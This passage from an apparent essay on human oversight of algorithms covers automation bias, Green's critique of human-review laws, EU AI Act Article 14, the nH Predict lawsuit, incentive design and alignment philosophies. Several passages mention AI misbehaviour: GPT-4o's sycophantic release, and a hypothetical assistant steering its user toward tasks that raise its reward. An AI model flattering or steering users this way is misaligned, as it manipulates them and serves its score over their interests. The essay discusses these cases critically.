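Not all the evidence points to deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not copy its assessments. That seems too strong, because the notes could also look the same if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors. The trial also does not show what doctors would have done with bad advice.

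### Review that makes reviewers think

Reviewers also need time. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to read everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline marks.

In one promising design, reviewers make a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, so they have their own view to compare with it. Organisations can also plant known errors among real cases and see who catches them. Bengio and colleagues mention such tests, sometimes called "reliance drills". A manager would learn much more from the results than from the overall rate at which staff agree with the system, because a high rate may mean either that staff are deferring or that the system is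 usually right.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of AI advice don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A reviewer can test an explanation only if she has other evidence to check it against, such as the patient's own account.

Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval before staff may overrule a score. This can prevent careless or prejudiced overrides. But if following the score takes one click and rejecting it takes half an hour, tired staff will follow it. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove much of that imbalance.

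Overseers also need practice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can similarly erode the skills that oversight requires. Users who must approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice at the underlying work.

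### Green's case against relying on human review

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that laws requiring human review can do harm even when everyone obeys them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. His argument has three steps:

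1. These policies permit governments to use risky algorithms because a person will correct the errors.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make faulty systems look safe, and let agencies and vendors blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

People who review algorithmic recommendations can err by accepting wrong ones or by overriding sound ones. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and several studies found that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges' discretion can therefore add a bias that the score did not have.

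Green illustrates the shift of blame with a wrongful arrest in Detroit. The police relied on a false facial recognition match, and their chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

He also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin court's decision about Eric Loomis. The court allowed the judge to consider a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change some, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

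Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Some reviewers do well, however. Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's screeners overrode many of their tool's errors. The screeners could check the score against what the caller said about the family, which a reviewer who has only the score cannot do. This suggests that the law should specify what reviewers need, though it also supports Green's demand for evidence before an agency relies on reviewers.

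Another reply is that review has purposes besides raising average accuracy. The widow whose file still lists her husband's wages needs someone who will listen and correct the record, even if reviewers are generally poor at improving predictions. Green can accept this, because he does not propose abolishing human review. He objects to using review to excuse a system that an agency should have repaired or rejected.

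His own remedy could fail in a similar way. An agency that wants a tool has a reason to commission favourable evidence, and a public majority may approve a system that mainly burdens a minority. The Dutch parliament had approved the harsh benefits law. Institutional review would have to meet the same four conditions as individual review, with reviewers who can understand the evidence and have no stake in a favourable answer.

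### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is an attempt to specify what reviewers need. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for deciding about public benefits, credit and jobs, but not ordinary social media feeds. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight measures that suit each system's risks and context.

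The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together these articles deal fairly well with what overseers can see, what they understand and what power they have, but less well with their motives. An insurer could train its doctors and give them full authority, then promote those who approve the least care. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks barely cover whether a person can realistically meet all their requirements at each decision.

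The duty would have applied to uses such as benefits and credit from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The delay gives organisations time to test whether their reviewers catch errors, but it also leaves people without this protection for longer.

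### nH Predict and care for older patients

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns what real review requires in American health insurance. Older patients leaving hospital often need further care in a nursing home. If they have a private Medicare Advantage plan, their insurer decides how much of that care to cover. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long the care will last.

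Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool in place of the claims review it had promised. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) adds the claim that members would not have paid as much for their insurance had they known.

The original complaint also alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, because patients win more than 90% of appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients who are refused care appeal. Even if both appeal figures are right, they would not establish a 90% error rate, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Roughly 998 of every 1,000 refusals would go unappealed, and nobody would know how many of those were wrong.

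In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that employees were under pressure to meet a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, employees formally had discretion but risked their performance ratings by using it.

UnitedHealth disputes the claims. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, said the tool does not make coverage determinations. Even if this is true, the tool could still have caused wrongful refusals, since the radiologists in the mammogram study also made their own decisions.

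In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company also reserved the arguments that federal Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the patients did not complete the required appeals and that they sued the wrong party.

The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, and dismissed the rest. The court later refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases.

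Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the court had ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the order covers papers going back to January 2017, including records of the cost savings expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce pay and performance records for its care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether employees had a reason to follow the tool, which inspecting its code would not reveal.

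In September 2026, nearly three years after the complaint, the parties were still preparing their arguments about whether one lawsuit could cover all the affected members. Patients who need a few weeks of nursing care cannot wait that long for a correction. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had reset the timetable in May, giving the plaintiffs until mid-September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) followed on 4 September, after the plaintiffs had objected to a new defence so close to that deadline.

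### Why measured revenue crowds out unmeasured harm

Better reviewers would not help much if developers kept rewarding the wrong objective. Developers know the most about a recommender and have the most direct power over it, so the obstacle to correcting it is often their motives. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains part of this problem. When an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, a strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others.

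Suppose a product team has 40 hours a week to divide between raising revenue and looking for harm to users. The team cares about both, but it values each further hour on either task a little less than the one before. After r hours on revenue, it values another hour at 40 − r, and after h hours looking for harm, it values another at 40 − h. Without a bonus, it spends 20 hours on each.

The company then adds a bonus worth b for each hour of revenue work. The team moves hours to revenue until the last hour on each task is equally attractive:

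40 − r + b = 40 − h

Since r + h = 40, the time left for harm is 20 − b/2.

| Bonus per hour of revenue work | Hours on revenue | Hours on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |

The team values its work on harm as much in the last row as in the first. It drops that work only because each hour spent on it now means losing the bonus for an hour of revenue work. If the team had no preference between the tasks without a bonus, even a tiny bonus would lead it to spend all its time on revenue.

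An equal bonus for reducing harm would restore the even split, but the company would need a good measure of harm. It can count revenue in money every day, while harm to a user's sleep or friendships may take months to appear and is also affected by other things in the user's life. If the company pays staff for improvements in a noisy survey, it partly rewards luck and gives them a reason to improve the survey results without helping users.

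Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do better to weaken the bonus for the easily measured one. The employer can also divide the tasks between teams. A team that works only on reducing harm has no revenue bonus to lose, but it also needs power over launches. Otherwise its proposals can fail, as Facebook's proposed fixes did when they threatened the company's main metric.

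The pressure also comes from outside the company. Bengio and colleagues point out that competition can force AI companies to choose between releasing products faster and reducing risks, while much of the harm falls on other people and legal liability remains unclear. A manager who delays a launch can show the directors the lost revenue much more easily than the harm the delay prevented.

Companies do not always neglect harm. Some harms reduce revenue, for example when users cancel their subscriptions, and many engineers take pride in protecting users. Some failures also have simpler causes, such as a missing test. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy when it released its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o. A developer can fix that kind of gap without changing how it awards bonuses.

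### Regulators, courts and users

Outside authorities can give a developer the motive it lacks. The European Commission is trying to do so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks this law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender itself. It also said that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks to users' well-being, and that the app's tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings.

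After a preliminary finding, the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides the case. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also demand internal documents, so it is better placed to find a fault than the outsiders who read X's published code. But a platform can change its ranking in an afternoon, and the Commission took two years to reach a preliminary view after opening the investigation in February 2024.

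The Commission also needs to know which changes would help. *Addictive online design* (2026), a report by the Commission's in-house Joint Research Centre, reviews the evidence on addictive features, the business model behind them and how well different policies work, including gaps and points of debate. If regulators order a change before they know that it works, they should measure its effects and be ready to withdraw it.

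American courts put pressure on companies by awarding damages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her mental health from childhood. Both companies disputed the verdict. The verdict concerned one person, so it is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments.

The verdict matters to developers mainly because thousands of similar claims are pending. One award is trivial beside either company's revenue, but the prospect of many more attaches a financial cost to harm that product teams could previously ignore. The awards may be the wrong size, since juries see the people who sue and not those whom the same features helped. A damages award also leaves the company to decide what to redesign.

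Australia has proposed letting users opt out of algorithmic feeds. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms in Europe to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. With an opt-out, people who like their ranked feed can keep it, and regulators don't have to decide which posts are good for them.

An opt-out helps only people who notice a problem and act on it. The experiment on X suggested that it may come too late for people who still follow the accounts they started following while the algorithm was on. It also doesn't help someone who stays on the ranked feed because all her friends use it and discuss what it shows them. An opt-out would work better if platforms asked everyone to choose at the start and remembered the answer, since many people never open a settings menu.

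### The case against heavy oversight

Adding human oversight can make an accurate system's results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who had the model therefore gained little from it, though written cases leave out the work of examining a patient and finding the relevant facts.

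The more accurate a recommender is, the more careful its reviewers have to be. The table shows how many correct recommendations they can overturn before they do more harm than good, assuming they catch 40% of its errors.

| Recommender's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Share of correct recommendations reviewers can spoil before they do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
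| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |

Catching each error also takes more review time as the system becomes more accurate. If each file takes 15 minutes, reviewing 1,000 files takes 250 hours, or about 31 hours per error caught for the most accurate system. A town might help more people by spending the money for these reviews on grants instead.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Wrongly stopping a frail patient's care can be much worse than paying for an unnecessary week. An organisation can account for this by reviewing every refusal and only a sample of approvals. It should also let the person concerned supply new facts, since a reviewer who has only the information the system used has little chance of improving on its recommendation.

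Delay can hurt the people oversight is supposed to protect. If a platform needed official approval for every change to its recommender's weights, it could not quickly undo a harmful one. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. For a feed, checking each change afterwards, with a duty to reverse it if harm appears, would often be better than requiring prior approval. Later checks would be a poor substitute for approval where the first error could cause someone to lose a home or a child.

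Oversight of feeds also threatens free speech. A government that can order a platform to show less "harmful" content may use that power against its critics, and an unannounced change in ranking would be much harder for users to detect than a ban. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as expression that the Constitution protects. The Court left open how far this protection applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

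The danger is smaller when an authority regulates a feature without judging what people post. A rule that autoplay must stop at midnight applies equally to a government minister's video and to one that mocks him. An order to reduce "divisive" content would require an official to decide which of the two was divisive.

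## How strongly ethical values should bind design

Engineers, like officials, make ethical judgements whenever they choose what a recommender should maximise and what it must never do. People disagree about how far ethical values should constrain those choices, and most hold a version of one of four positions.

### Four positions

Some people think designers should follow users' choices and leave ethics to the users, because a company shouldn't decide how its customers ought to live. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how developers train chatbots, find this view incomplete but state the case for it. Training on preferences produces assistants that most people can use comfortably, while an assistant trained to improve its users may seem intrusive or moralising and drive them away. The revealed-preference defence adds the premise that people are better off when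 they get what they choose. Someone can reject that premise and still hold the view, believing that people often choose badly but have a right to do so.

Others want designers to include users' welfare in the objective. Anderson and colleagues argue that every chatbot provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. People trust mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things, but training a chatbot on approval does little to encourage this. In the proposed mode, users would choose the chatbot's role: a "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks with them, and a "coach" challenges them.

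One of the paper's examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each answer separately would not penalise this. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train for the longer run. The least demanding is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, although researchers would have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to follow up with users and favour the kinds of conversation they regretted least. For travel recommendations, Uğurel and Yabe similarly propose minimising regret, which they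 define as how much worse the chosen option turned out than one the person passed over.

A third group treats rights and dignity as limits that no amount of benefit can override. Kant held that people owe one another certain duties unconditionally, and *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) describes modern human rights as resting on this idea. A designer who accepted it would refuse to build a feed that deceives people, even if the deception made most of them happier. Seymour and colleagues themselves propose respect only as one design goal alongside others such as fairness.

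Some feminist philosophers object that Kant's version of respect is based on an abstract capacity to reason and leaves out people's needs and relationships. The philosopher Charles Mills, who wanted to repair the theory rather than abandon it, argued that it describes a person without a race and so does not account for the habits of disrespect that racism has left behind.

Finally, contractualists think that the people a system affects should settle its standards through a fair procedure. On their view, a standard binds people with different values because they have agreed to it, or would under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, say that this avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others.

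### Weights and limits

A designer who weighs wrongs heavily and one who forbids them may make the same design choices for years before they disagree. Suppose a welfare office is choosing between three policies, A, B and C. Each produces some total benefit, but A and B, unlike C, also wrong some people, for instance by accusing them of fraud without letting them answer. The office could score each policy as its benefit minus λ times the number of people wronged, where λ is the amount of benefit it would give up to avoid wronging one person.

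| Policy | Benefit | People wronged | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 87.5 | 85 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The office picks A when λ is 0.5, B when it is 1 and C when it is 5. Its choice changes from A to B at two thirds and from B to C at 4, where the two options tie in each case. The office would also pick C under a limit of zero wrongs, so anyone who saw only this decision could not tell whether it had used a limit or a weight of 5.

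Suppose C's benefit falls to 10. With λ at 5, B scores 65 and C only 10, so the office switches to B and accepts five wrongs. Under the limit, it would still choose C. Raising λ to 17 would also bring it back to C, but it would switch to B again if B's benefit doubled to 180, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty at any fixed λ.

People who favour weights think this example supports their view. Choosing C now spares five people but gives up 80 units of benefit to others, some of whom may suffer more without it than the five would have. People who favour limits reply that the five gain nothing from what others receive, and that an office willing to falsely accuse them for a large enough benefit treats them as something it can trade.

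Someone who wants to follow users' choices would ask whether the people in the third column had consented. If the users of a music app knowingly accept a policy's risks to themselves, there may be no wrong to count, but the people accused of fraud have not accepted any risks. A contractualist would ask who decided what counts as a wrong and who set λ, since both are assumed in the table.

Limits provide no way to choose between two permitted policies, or among policies that all break them. Without C, a limit of zero wrongs would rule out both A and B, while the weighted score would still produce a choice. This problem is worse in large systems. If an office makes 100,000 decisions and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wronging someone, it should expect about ten wrongs, and its chance of none is about one in 22,000. A strict limit on outcomes would forbid almost any large system, including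 one run entirely by people.

A limit on conduct is easier to keep than a guarantee about outcomes. The office can promise reasons and a chance to reply to everyone it refuses, even though it cannot promise never to refuse a deserving applicant. The right to be an exception that Cen and Raghavan propose is a limit on conduct.

Designers can also combine weighing with fixed limits. Anderson and colleagues would weigh goals such as helpfulness and truthfulness against each other, but set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. A limit above zero is a compromise. A limit of five wrongs, for example, would permit B, and no gain could justify a sixth wrong, but the first five people would have no protection.

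### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption in much work on AI that a system should ultimately serve people's preferences and that any faults come from measuring them badly.

They argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. A woman may prefer one job to another because it leaves her time for her children. A ranking of the jobs records her conclusion without the reason, so it is little help in predicting what she would want once the children had left home.

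Systems trained on preferences usually give every outcome a single number, which assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this assumption in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where most people can weigh quality against cost. The assumption fits harder choices badly. A man deciding whether to care for his father or take a post abroad may find neither option better. The options aren't equal either, because then a slightly higher salary would settle the matter, and it doesn't. The standard theory of rational choice also covers how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable, so a bully with consistent preferences can meet its requirements.

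An assistant that works across many tasks can also be rewarded for steering its user toward the tasks it scores best on. Suppose it scores 0.9 for helping a user with a poem and 0.4 for helping with a tax return, because tax returns are harder to do well. If the developers train it to maximise its total score over a year, it gains 0.5 each time it persuades her to put off her taxes and write a poem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that try to do each task well without ranking one series of tasks against another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

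They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road even if its passenger is in a hurry. Developers already train chatbots partly this way, though they don't describe it in these terms. Raters who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and those are standards for an assistant. The raters' preferences are evidence of how to apply these standards.

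A good general assistant, on this account, does not assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide with good information and does not pretend that one option is best. It gives the person's lasting values more weight than a passing request. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone, and might refuse to help.

The same paper opposes adding up many people's preferences. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories, and most say yes, their answers don't show whether the copying is acceptable, and writers could reasonably claim a veto. Similarly, if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on the majority's judgement will miss them too, so the developer may do better to choose raters from the people such abuse targets.

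The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. If every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, its goal must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt these premises because people cannot always rank their options and have no agreed scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

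A defender of preferences can reply that considered preferences already include ethical concerns. For example, a user who thinks about writers' rights may prefer a chatbot that doesn't copy writers. The dispute is then partly about words, but it still affects what developers ask and whom they ask. People may answer "Would you enjoy this?" and "Is this acceptable?" differently, and writers have a claim to answer the second question even if they never use the chatbot.

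A more serious weakness of role-based standards is that the standards themselves can be bad. The Dutch officials who pursued parents over small errors were largely doing what their office and parliament expected of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They lean towards requiring developers to be able to justify those standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

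### Approximating an agreement

Real negotiations take far too long for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. Levine and colleagues propose "resource-rational contractualism", in which a system estimates what people would agree to and spends more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. Applying an existing rule takes the least effort. Simulating a negotiation between the people affected takes more, and bringing real people together, as citizens' assemblies do, takes the most.

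This approach treats rules as summaries of earlier agreements. In one example, a town bans noise after ten at night, but every neighbour of a New Year's Eve party has accepted an invitation and agreed to the noise. A system that understood the rule's purpose would allow an exception. By the same reasoning, an assistant may follow its owner's wishes, provided that it does not severely harm other people or stop their assistants from working for them.

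Levine and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement by multiplying together each person's gain over having no agreement. Suppose arrangement X gives three people gains of 10, 10 and 1, and arrangement Y gives each person 5. X has the higher total, 21 against 15, but Y has the higher product, 125 against 100. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the others gain. The measure therefore allows trade-offs between people's gains but protects each person from being left with nothing. This protection is weak, since gains of 100, 100 and 0.1 still have a product of 1,000, well above Y's 125.

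The system then subtracts a penalty for the computation each method of deciding uses. If a rule leads to X and scores 99 (100 − 1), while a simulated negotiation leads to Y and scores 115 (125 − 10), the system should use the negotiation. If the rule also leads to Y, the system should apply the rule and score 124 (125 − 1). This arithmetic requires a common scale for computation and human benefit, and the paper does not say how to find one.

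To test the idea, the researchers gave language models 240 cases, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague whom nobody can reach. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models instructed to follow rules did badly on these hard cases. Models instructed to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the longest answers, and models instructed to choose a method first fell in between. The researchers used the contractualist standard to decide which answers were correct, so the result shows that models can apply the method but is not independent evidence that the method leads to good decisions. A system may also wrongly assume that the colleague would consent, and the colleague cannot be reached to correct the mistake.

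Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, include this kind of reasoning among their tools and think it could help an AI moderator see why it should not ban members of a minority who reclaim a slur as a mark of identity. But they place the main fault outside the individual system, because a recommender that does exactly what its operator wants can still do harm if the operator wants the wrong thing. A user hopes for meaningful connection, the recommender records engagement, the company counts daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the user hoped for. Engineers who repaired only the recommender would still face managers and investors who wanted the same metrics as before.

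"Full-stack alignment" means changing AI systems and the institutions around them together. Edelman and colleagues want to achieve this with "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to people and separate values from cravings and slogans. They think written principles do this no better than preference rankings. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" does not settle whether an AI should supply them, explain the material or refuse.

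The main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people first said that the Bible forbids abortion, then mentioned whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judge which considerations are wiser in which situations, and a program combines their judgements. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

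That is a high figure for such a divisive subject. But the method deliberately filters out ideological statements, so a participant who sincerely believes that scripture settles the question may find that the final graph includes a milder, related view instead of hers. Any thick model has to exclude something, and the people who design the filter have some power over the result.

The two proposals also differ on what an agreement is for. Levine and colleagues measure mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare, though they say other measures would work. Edelman and colleagues think preferences leave out much of what people care about. A developer could try the first proposal in a single product, but the second needs new institutions, such as an intermediary that would bargain for thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much the users' lives improved by their own standards.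 Paying the company this way would give it a better motive, but also a reason to influence how the intermediary measured improvement. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their programme is still mostly theoretical.

### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. A platform would do this if it secretly withheld dieting videos from a user with a suspected eating disorder. Critics fear that any system optimised for welfare will treat users this way, and that its designers will pass off their own tastes as other people's interests.

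Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the well-being mode, get a short reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be free to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want someone to audit these too. This meets most of the objection, but it also lets someone who wants only flattery stay with a flattering chatbot, and he may be the person it harms most.

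*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) offers a different reply. It observes that recommenders usually predict what people will consume and leave self-control to them. It proposes an algorithm that guides people towards more enriching content, and claims that this merely uncovers desires that temptation has obscured. If so, the algorithm overrides nothing that the user really wants. But a platform would need users to confirm this, however sure its engineers are, because someone who watches cookery programmes all evening may have no hidden wish for documentaries.

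Respect for persons can be a reason to help people or to leave them alone. Seymour and colleagues contrast a Kantian respect that mainly avoids interference with the philosopher Robin Dillon's "care respect", which means responding to people's needs and helping them pursue their ends. They also note that guiding a visually impaired person without asking is considerate but disrespectful, because it reduces the person's control. Asking first would satisfy both kinds of respect, and a recommender can often ask.

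The objection doesn't apply to limits that protect other people. A rule that forbids a benefits office from treating nationality as a sign of fraud, for example, doesn't override anyone's choice about their own life.

### Whose values, and how exact

Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values for recommenders by merging four earlier lists, adding to them and consulting about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that includes companies, universities and campaign groups. They do not claim that the list is universal, and its values conflict. For example, one user's free expression can make others feel unsafe. Privacy is a reason not to infer that someone has a disease, even if an early warning would help.

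Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, would settle such conflicts by basing AI systems on values that people with different moral outlooks can endorse. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) objects that cultures understand fairness differently, so this approach risks moral relativism and systems that behave inconsistently across regions.

Rules can differ between places without implying relativism. A contractualist can hold that it is wrong everywhere to impose a standard that people could reasonably reject, and still expect countries to settle on different rules about swearing. Machidon's objection is stronger where a local majority supports discrimination. The minority then needs a veto or a fixed right, which brings back limits. His preference for objective principles also does not settle who would identify them.

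People will sometimes disagree about which values a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this matters little if the system hardly affects outsiders, since each group can use its own system. They hope people can at least agree on minimum safety standards for systems that would harm outsiders. They are probably right that a few rules are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome, but a minimum standard leaves most of a feed's design undecided.

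Vagueness is another common complaint. Edelman and colleagues mention a public exercise that produced the principle "The AI should be fun", which nobody could apply consistently. Levine and colleagues reply that useful rules are often inexact. A sign reading "emergency vehicles only" might reasonably allow an ordinary car carrying medical staff but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend, and listing every such exception would defeat the sign's purpose.

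A court can interpret an inexact rule, give its reasons and hear an appeal, but a ranking formula needs a number, so designers have to turn each value into something they can measure. Like any proxy, that measure can fail. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires about life satisfaction, with follow-ups days or weeks later. To protect privacy, they would collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. A company would have to watch for people dropping out, but being able to count clicks exactly doesn't make them a better measure.

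### Useful service and neutral objectives

Personalised rankings bring shoppers measurable benefits, so restricting them may make some people worse off. In the table, C produces 30 units less benefit than A. Anderson and colleagues limit the loss by keeping ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can soon tell whether an answer is good. *Recommendation and Temptation* adds that a recommender that rewards enriching content would encourage people to make more of it, so some of the benefit could return later. Neither point removes the loss entirely. For example, a feed that hid every post about self-harm might protect some teenagers but cut others off from people who understand them.

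Stray and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid "bad" without some idea of "good". They are answering some defenders of engagement ranking, who say it is at least neutral because it doesn't favour any idea of a good life. A rule against false news doesn't determine which of a thousand true stories to show. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about preferences. An interviewer could ask about endlessly many comparisons, so somebody has to decide which matter. To find out whether a person values integrity, the interviewer might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth, but choosing that question requires some idea of what integrity is.

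These arguments show that no objective is completely neutral. A platform can still be neutral in a narrower sense, by applying the same ranking rule to every party's posts and declining to judge their opinions. There are good reasons to want this, mostly to do with free speech, but they are ethical reasons, so a company that acts on them is making an ethical choice itself rather than leaving ethics to its users.

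### Why principles in code are not enough

Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, uses the word "algorethics" for building ethical principles into algorithms from the start. Machidon calls this "necessary but ultimately inadequate". He argues that a recommender reduces a person to data about past behaviour, whatever principles its engineers adopt. Companies that profit from engagement are unlikely to add protections that lower it, and nobody has a standard way to test whether a recommender is ethical. He would add regulation, research that combines computing with fields such as psychology and theology, and lessons for children, which he compares to teaching bicycle safety.

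Machidon's point about profit is the most persuasive, and it fits Facebook's reluctance to launch fixes that reduced its main metric. His point about reducing people to data proves less than he thinks. A doctor's notes also reduce a patient to a few facts, and the harm depends on what the notes omit and whether anyone can add it. Machidon calls education the most effective way to build resistance to manipulation, but he doesn't compare its results with those of regulation. Education also leaves users to resist a feed themselves, including those who find it hardest.

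*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) similarly argues that many better metrics deserve serious experiments, but warns that they leave large platforms with the same surveillance and the same power over users. Its example of richer feedback is Facebook's move from a single "like" to several emotional reactions. Facebook's later history supports the warning, because the company still decided alone how much each reaction counted.

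### Where the positions part

The four positions overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Someone who wants systems to follow users' choices can also support an optional well-being mode, and hardly anyone defends deceiving people about how a system works. Three disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts.

One question is whether a gain to many people can justify wronging a few. Evidence about the size of the gain can't settle this, because a limit on wronging people applies however large the gain is.

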